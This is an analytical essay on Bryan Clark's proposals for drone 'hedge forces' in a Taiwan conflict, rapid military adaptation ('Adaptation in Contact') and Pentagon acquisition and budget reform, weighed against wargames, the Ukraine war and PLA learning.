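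Eight of the 16-missile vessels would carry 128 missiles, about as many as one of the Navy's Ticonderoga-class cruisers. The PLA would have to find and sink eight targets to remove the same firepower, although each would be easier to sink because a small uncrewed vessel has little defense of its own.

Clark also reports that war games over the previous year with American, Australian and Japanese officers suggested that China could overwhelm US destroyers and successfully attack aircraft carriers well into a war in the Western Pacific. He doesn't describe a scenario or say how many games were played or how many ships were lost, so a reader can't tell whether this happened every time or under one set of assumptions.

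Clark and Byrd describe two games in much more detail, held first in Japan and then in Australia. Military officers and defense civilians from the same three countries took part, along with industry experts. The games were set in 2035. The United States was trying to break a blockade of Taiwan, and Japan was defending itself, so Australia had to face an attacker alone. Three teams had the same crewed ships and aircraft, but one had large drones, another had small drones and the third had a mix. Software used probabilities to decide who won each engagement.

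The finding about American destroyers and carriers cannot have come from these games, because Hudson staff played the American forces from a largely scripted plan and those forces never interacted with the teams. Clark and Byrd also acknowledge that they did not model communications jamming or examine long-term supply and repair, two of the biggest uncertainties for any plan that depends on drones near Taiwan.

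### One destroyer or 150 missiles

Clark compares the price of a $3 billion destroyer with that of a $20 million ballistic missile, so one ship costs as much as 150 missiles. On these prices alone, China would break even if only one missile in 150 sank a ship.

In practice, China would probably need far fewer missiles. Suppose a destroyer's defenses stop nine missiles out of ten and two hits put it out of action. China would then need about 20 missiles on average, which together cost $400 million. The destroyer would also have fired many expensive interceptors.

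But the comparison leaves out most of what it takes to hit a moving ship. China also has to pay for satellites, radars, launchers and a network that can track the destroyer until the missile arrives. A destroyer can serve for decades, but China can use each missile only once, and firing it at a ship means having one fewer to use against an air base. The comparison also omits some of what the United States would lose with the ship, including the crew's lives and the years it takes to build a replacement.

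Clark doesn't treat the ratio as decisive either. In the same article he asks the Navy to consider a new cruiser that would probably cost more than $5 billion, the price of 250 missiles. He wants it because it could carry more than 130 missiles, including some that fly over 1,500 nautical miles, so it could defend itself better and attack from farther away. He would pair it with small warships called corvettes, at no more than about $700 million each. A corvette would cost at most as much as about 35 missiles, but it would take fewer hits to sink.

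### Would drones change the balance?

Pettyjohn and Campbell agree with Clark that drones need help from missiles. They estimate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles could damage about 10 ships, while the drones alone would hit only two or three. If every raid did equally well, damaging 140 ships would take 14 raids, with 1,400 drones and 700 Harpoons. China's navy has more than 140 major warships, not counting civilian transports.

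Taiwan would not have to hit every ship. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's amphibious ships can land 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with about 156,000 Allied troops on the first day of the Normandy invasion. The same ships would therefore have to cross repeatedly. A ship disabled for several days on its first crossing could not carry the next wave, even if it stayed afloat.

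Their defense would begin about 80 kilometers from Taiwan with long-range drones, drone boats, underwater vehicles and cruise missiles. From 40 to 5 kilometers out, mines would slow the landing craft and push them into the path of more drones. Short-range drones would attack over the last 5 kilometers and on the beaches. Like Clark, they expect jamming, so they would have the weapons attack any approaching ship without waiting for precise targeting data.

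The main disagreement is over who should own the drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell think the hellscape makes more sense as a Taiwanese plan than an American one. Unless American troops are on the island, they would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so they would have fewer. Geography supports this view, because the nearest Japanese island, though about 110 kilometers from Taiwan, lies to the east, while an invasion fleet would approach from the west. An American hedge force would therefore have to place its short-range drones on Taiwan before the war or bring them close on larger craft while under attack.

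Taiwan's drones are expensive because their makers avoid Chinese parts, and its military has too few people, too little training and no clear plan for using them. Roy warned in August that Taiwan might struggle to apply the lessons of the Ukraine and Iran wars to local conditions (*How useful are the Ukraine and Iran wars to Taiwan's defence strategy?*, 2026). An Australian security expert said drones were unlikely to fundamentally change the military balance across the strait, according to a September news report in Focus Taiwan (*Drones unlikely to offer Taiwan asymmetric edge over China*, 2026).

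Clark could accept much of that, because his plan uses drones to delay and expose the fleet while other weapons destroy it. Even in this smaller role, enough drones must survive China's opening attack. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that the PLA could fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to hunt for launchers, so Taiwan would need mobile air defenses to keep those aircraft from lingering overhead. Ukraine's naval drones drove Russian warships away from its coast, but they never had to stop a large fleet making a short crossing under heavy air cover.

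### If Taiwan keeps fighting

By 2026, Clark expected a long war if Taiwan chose to keep fighting, and his 2023 plan with Patt had already allowed for one. They wanted Washington to arrange new supply routes with allies, bring allied and commercial factories into weapons production, and help allies buy systems that would slow an attack. The aim was partly to convince Chinese leaders that they couldn't take Taiwan quickly and present the world with a finished conquest.

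This may be the most persuasive part of dissuasion, because Beijing can see factories and supply agreements without interpreting an obscure signal. But a hedge force would use up its drones quickly, and China could try to stop replacements from reaching the island. The threat of a long war will worry Chinese leaders only if they believe Taiwan can keep receiving weapons, food and fuel.

The same problem arises if China pressures Taiwan without invading. Pompeo and Clark call a blockade or quarantine China's most likely way to put military pressure on the island, and Clark and Byrd concede that a defense built to stop a landing doesn't address either. Drones waiting near the beaches can do little about a coast guard ship that turns back merchant vessels far offshore without firing a shot. Clark suggests that automated corvettes could help fight a blockade by serving as remote missile launchers,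 but American leaders would still have to decide whether to shoot first.

### What the Navy has adopted

The Navy has quickly adopted Clark's language. Admiral Daryl Caudle endorsed hedge forces in his first speech as chief of naval operations in 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Chief of Naval Operations Unveils "Fighting Instructions" at U.S. Naval War College* (2026) describes Caudle's new guide to how the Navy organizes and fights, released on February 9, 2026, with a "Hedge Strategy" at its center. The strategy relies on what he calls tailored forces. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that he wants their commanders to always act on their own initiative, even when networks are working.

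Caudle called the document a framework and deliberately left out some regions and types of equipment, according to *West 2026* (Fabey, 2026). A couple of months later, in CSIS's *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations*, an interviewer asked him whether the fleet was putting the framework into practice and whether he was happy with the progress. Caudle said yes, but he was judging his own strategy, and his answer doesn't indicate how many drones are in place near Taiwan.

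The Navy was also testing uncrewed systems in the Middle East, Latin America and the Pacific before the new strategy. Clark praised those experiments in December 2025 but complained that the service still treated drones as an addition to its crewed fleet. If a hedge force succeeds, he would let the Navy buy fewer crewed ships and aircraft or delay replacing them. Caudle describes uncrewed systems as a complement to the main fleet, and GovCIO Media reported that he also supports the Trump administration's plan to enlarge that fleet. The Navy has accepted Clark's case for hedge forces but not the cuts that were supposed to help pay for them.

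## Why does Clark put speed of adaptation ahead of better weapons?

A hedge force might wait near Taiwan for years, giving the PLA time to find its weaknesses. By 2026, Clark wanted a military that could keep changing the weapons it had, and he had stopped looking for ones that would stay ahead of China's. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Clark and his colleagues call this approach Adaptation in Contact.

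Adaptation is a loop in which forces collect data whenever they meet an opponent, engineers and operators use it to change tactics, software or equipment, and the military sends the tested changes back to the force before the opponent can react.

Suppose a Chinese ship jams an American drone boat's radio during a standoff in the South China Sea. The boat records the signal, and engineers write software that switches frequencies in a different pattern. They test it in a simulator against the recorded jamming and send it to every similar boat that week. They learn in the next standoff whether it works. Clark counts gray-zone encounters and electronic contests as contact, so all of this can happen without anyone firing a shot.

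Clark told From the Crow's Nest that the project began with the question of how Ukraine had held off Russia with such a small military. He gives more credit to how quickly Ukrainians changed their drones, software and AI than to the technologies themselves, which many analysts cite as the reason.

### From faster decisions to faster updates

Adaptation in Contact shifts Clark's focus from making better and faster decisions during a battle to what happens between battles. Clark and colleagues argue that an update can help every unit with the same equipment, while a brilliant decision helps only the unit that made it, and an enemy countermeasure can cancel it at once.

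The two ideas are compatible, but the second limits what the first can achieve. Planning software can combine a force's jammers in new ways, but if the enemy has learned to ignore those jammers, the force needs different ones.

This is also why the authors think AI alone won't be enough. Without a way to turn ideas into changes in the field, they write, AI "simply thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks." Suppose countering a new Chinese jammer takes 100 days: 10 to devise a fix and 90 to clear the data, test the fix, find the money and deliver it. An AI system that devises fixes ten times faster would cut the total only to 91 days, while halving the other 90 days without AI would cut it to 55.

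Clark and his colleagues would shorten those 90 days with "digital rails": data pipelines to carry raw information from the field to engineers, simulations to test possible changes under difficult conditions, and secure channels to deliver approved updates within hours. They want several separate loops with a few shared services, because a single central system would move at the pace of its slowest mission. A drone's radio software might change every week, while a submarine's combat system would need much longer.

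### When the better weapon still wins

Clark and colleagues say their analysis shows that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with better firepower and equipment. A simple example with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen.

In a hypothetical year-long war, one side's missile hits 80 percent of the time when new, but after four weeks the enemy finds a countermeasure and the rate falls to 20 percent. That side fields a new version once a year, so its average hit rate is about 25 percent. The other side's missile hits 50 percent of the time when new and also falls to 20 percent after four weeks, but a new version arrives every eight weeks, so its average hit rate is about 36 percent.

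The result depends on how quickly countermeasures appear. If each side needed more than 26 weeks to find one, the better missile would have the higher average. It would also do better in a war that ended in the first month.

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence that countermeasures now come quickly. In Defense One's *The Pentagon chooses learning over losing* (2025), Clark points to Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell that costs more than $100,000. Less than a year into the war, Russian jamming was making it miss. In late 2025, Patriot interceptors began missing Russian ballistic missiles that followed new flight paths and arrived in large numbers, so American and Ukrainian engineers had to reprogram decades-old software. But Patriot also shows the limits of the argument, because the engineers were trying to save a very good weapon that Ukraine could not have replaced with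 something cheap and quickly updated.

The opening of a war over Taiwan is the hardest case for Clark's argument. In the wargame that he and Patt cite, the heavy aircraft losses occurred over only about three weeks, which leaves little time to learn. American forces would have to do most of their adapting beforehand, using data from peacetime encounters. Clark wants them to use feints in those encounters, but the PLA can do the same, and if American forces learn from a Chinese feint, they will quickly make the wrong changes.

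### Prussia's railways and Ukraine's naval drones

Clark and his colleagues' main historical comparison is with nineteenth-century railways. They argue that although every major European power had railways and telegraph lines by the late 1800s, only Prussia built the organizations to use them well in war. Its armies gathered faster than its opponents could react, which helped it win the wars that unified Germany. Clark and his colleagues expect cloud computing, AI and digital manufacturing to follow the same pattern, since almost everyone can get them.

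The comparison supports their point about organization better than their point about learning. Prussian staff officers spent years preparing timetables and then carried them out, whereas Adaptation in Contact is supposed to keep changing the plan. Better weapons also mattered. In 1866, Prussian infantry had rifles that were much faster to reload than the Austrians' rifles.

Teams of Ukrainian operators and engineers used data from each naval drone attack to change the boats' hulls, explosives and ability to steer themselves. According to Clark and colleagues, this small force kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended ports without fielding a "wonder weapon."

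Ukrainian anti-ship missiles also contributed to Russia's defeat at sea by sinking the fleet's flagship in April 2022, and Turkey closed the straits to warships, which kept Russia from sending replacements from its other fleets. The drones are good evidence that rapid changes can make a cheap weapon much more dangerous, but they don't show how much of the defeat came from speed alone.

The advantage also may not last. The authors call the ability to keep adapting a durable advantage that could amount to a revolution in warfare, but Clark told From the Crow's Nest that the land war had reached a stalemate partly because the Russians had also learned to adapt. If an enemy can copy the learning process, both sides may need speed just to avoid losing.

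### Three barriers inside the Pentagon

Clark and colleagues identify three barriers that slow the American loop. One is the gap between the people who fight and the people who buy their equipment. Traditionally, headquarters staff predict what the military will need, write detailed requirements and pass them to acquisition officials. Clark and Patt complain in a 2025 article, *The Pentagon Should Abandon Soviet-Era Centralized Planning*, that the joint version of this process took two years, by which time the threat and the technology had changed.

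Clark and Patt prefer Ukraine's newer system, in which soldiers have the final say over what gets built. They say the requirements process Ukraine inherited from Moscow had left 87 percent of needs unmet. Under the newer system, Delta began as a single battlefield map, and programmers added features as soldiers asked for them. Clark and Patt also report that automated navigation and targeting raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 20 to 70 percent.

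Clark wants the Pentagon to start from a problem commanders have now and compare possible solutions, instead of studying future needs. This makes sense for drones and software, but is less convincing for a submarine, whose designers must choose its size and reactor many years before it faces an enemy.

The separation between military operations and intelligence also slows adaptation. Intelligence agencies release information to the armed forces through a deliberate process that protects their sources and keeps their work from becoming too military. Clark thinks this takes too long when a recording of an enemy radar may be useful for only a short time. He wants signals intelligence to go directly to the engineers who develop countermeasures, with software removing details that would reveal how the agencies got it. A software error could expose a source that took years to develop, so someone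 would still have to decide which data is safe to release automatically.

The remaining barrier is the budget process. Pentagon officials write budgets about three years before the money becomes available, and Congress assigns much of it to particular programs. Clark and Patt were already criticizing this in 2021, when a Defense One summary of their work noted that moving money out of a failing program could take two years or more. In *The Pentagon Needs Budget Agility to Compete with China*, they proposed that Congress also fund missions, such as defending bases in Japan or Poland against missiles. Defense officials and regional commanders could then decide together what to buy.

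Ships, aircraft and radars would have kept their own budget lines. Acquisition Talk's *To compete with China, DoD requires a new paradigm for budgeting* (2021) objected that this left budgeting for such weapons unchanged. By 2026, Clark was putting more hope in portfolios, which group related programs under one official who can move money among them without going back to Congress.

### Buying the 75 percent solution

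Congress took up many of these ideas in the SPEED Act, a bill to make the Pentagon buy weapons faster. The bill aimed to cut the requirements process to 90 days or less. At Hudson Institute's *The Need for Speed* (2025), Clark and Patt discussed it with its sponsors, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee. Smith recalled an Army radio program that began in 2004 and took nine years to reach initial production.

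Rogers wanted officials to buy a product that solved 75 percent of a problem, improve it slightly and leave the rest for a later contract. Clark explained that if time is the main limit, whatever an official can get by the deadline counts as success. But the missing 25 percent is sometimes essential, since a drone that works everywhere except under heavy jamming may be useless against China.

Clark also asked about money for test ranges and simulations, which he considers essential. New ideas pile up if each has to be tested on a physical range. He would run more tests virtually and put instruments on deployed units, so that ordinary operations produce test data. Virtual tests also hide new tactics from Chinese satellites, but a simulated PLA can do only what American analysts already expect.

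In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced changes close to what Clark had wanted. By Clark's account, Hegseth ended the joint requirements process, gave portfolio officials control over funding and contracts, and required new systems to have published interfaces. Any company could then write software for a missile's seeker or navigation without asking the original manufacturer. Clark called this a revolutionary change in mindset. He also said he had worked with the Pentagon before the announcement, so his assessment was not independent.

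Clark described the abolished process as a "rubber stamp" for what the services already wanted. If so, ending it may not change much unless the services want different things. Rogers made a similar point in June when he said Congress had for years given the Pentagon new powers that officials hadn't used.

### Does China have a plan B?

Clark thinks China is still making the mistake he wants the Pentagon to stop making. He told From the Crow's Nest that Beijing was arguably relying on a stockpile of long-range ballistic missiles and, because it had not prepared to adapt, had no real "plan B" if American forces found a countermeasure.

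A countermeasure would be hard to find quickly. New jamming software might protect a moving ship, but a runway can't move, so protecting it takes shelters, interceptors and spare bases, which depend more on construction and production than on software. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, expected a PLA missile campaign to be much larger and more sophisticated than Iran's in its *China-Taiwan Update, June 26, 2026* (2026). But it doubted that the DF-17, a Chinese hypersonic missile, would make American and allied missile defenses useless.

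The PLA also seems to be preparing for the possibility that a quick attack fails. A Pentagon assessment from December 2025, described in Army Recognition's *China adapts Russia-Ukraine war lessons to shape Taiwan conflict planning*, concluded that the PLA now expects a long, intense war over Taiwan and is working on logistics and cooperation between its services. These preparations don't show that the PLA could change its equipment in a few weeks.

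Clark's own remarks weaken his claim further. In the same interview, he said China uses gray-zone operations to learn how the United States and its neighbors react, and that it could use the results to develop weapons. In November 2025, he had written that America's adversaries already swap commercial parts in and out of their weapons.

Whether the PLA learns the right lessons is a separate question. Lee and Bondar, in their October 2026 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treat the war in Ukraine as China's military laboratory. They trace how its lessons move from the Chinese analysts who first notice a battlefield innovation to PLA training, procurement, hardware and force structure. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*, published in April 2026 in ISW's *Contemporary & Future War* series, is more skeptical. It argues that the PLA interprets foreign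 wars through its existing ideas and production programs, and that its heavy investment in AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones is probably distorting what it learns.

The two studies are compatible, since an army can notice a new drone within weeks and still treat it as proof of the need for something already in production. PLA writing on the Iran war could fit either account. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that Chinese authors stressed how cheap drones used up expensive interceptors, a problem PLA researchers had studied before the war. They may have anticipated the problem or mainly noticed what they already believed.

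Published articles can't settle this. Jamestown Foundation's *Watching Beijing Watching Moscow*, a review of Chinese writing on Ukraine, treats such sources as signs of the PLA's priorities but warns against using them to predict its behavior. The PLA may also be learning more directly. In June 2026, the European Union's foreign policy chief said the EU had verified reports that China trained Russian soldiers to fight in Ukraine. Beijing rejected the claim. ISW suggested that such cooperation could help the PLA modernize its doctrine.

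Clark has a stronger case when he says that the PLA has little practice at changing during a war, but the United States can't count on that weakness lasting.

### What speed costs

Clark admits that officials created the slow procedures during the Cold War to prevent fraud, waste and the purchase of the wrong weapon. The delays mattered less then, because major weapons took 20 years to build anyway. A portfolio official who can move money quickly can also rescue a favorite program before anyone outside notices that it is failing. In their budget article, Clark and Patt (2021) wanted better transparency and clear measures of results to go with the new freedom. Those safeguards matter even more when officials can act without asking Congress.

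Quick fixes can also create new weaknesses. At Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Joe Kochan, who runs an industry group for wireless technology, described units that attach a Starlink satellite terminal to a vehicle and complete their mission, after which officials discover that they bypassed the cybersecurity rules. A fast update channel makes such weaknesses more dangerous because it could deliver a programming error or an enemy's malicious code to hundreds of drones within hours, though separate loops would limit the damage.

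Constant change also makes mass production harder. Sam Lisbonne of Saronic, which makes drone boats, said at the same event that building in large numbers usually requires identical products. His company keeps the boat the same and changes the sensors, payloads and software. This is a sensible compromise, but it won't help if the enemy finds a weakness in the hull.

Training and repair have to keep up too. Clark would keep common training and supplies for the general-purpose force and let contractors own and operate more of the specialized equipment in each region. Contractors know these systems best, but having them operate the equipment could place their civilian employees close to the fighting.

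Commercial data centers pose a similar problem at home, and Clark concedes that they could become targets. He compares them to railways in the American Civil War, which Confederate forces attacked because the Union made better use of them. He wants a "bright line" between commercial and military work so that civilians don't support operations without knowing it. That would keep engineers from becoming combatants by accident, but it would do less to protect a data center that runs military simulations alongside hospital records.

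### How far the Pentagon has moved

By late 2026, the Pentagon was creating an Autonomous Warfare Command. Tucker (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the command has a big task but can learn from Patriot and from Maven, the military's AI-enabled data system. Patriot is a warning as well as a model, because its batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

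A single command could give drone units a clear sponsor, but it could also become the kind of central office that Clark and colleagues warn about if every update has to pass through it. Livingstone (2026) reported in October, in *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war*, that David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, praised the new command but still called for "urgent revolutionary institutional change."

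The Army's new robotics technicians may be a better sign of change in daily practice. In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*, Tucker (2026) reports that the head of Special Forces training thinks autonomous warfare requires more than drone pilots and mechanics. Soldiers who can modify their own equipment would narrow the gap between combat units and the people who buy equipment for them. CSIS's *Out-Adapting the Enemy* describes an imagined future Army in which small units routinely modify their drones and jammers.

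These changes resemble Clark's proposals, but the war in Ukraine was pushing the Pentagon in the same direction. The Pentagon was also still far from the rapid AI transformation it wanted. In August 2026, nine months after Hegseth's announcement, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identified eight remaining bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as its example.
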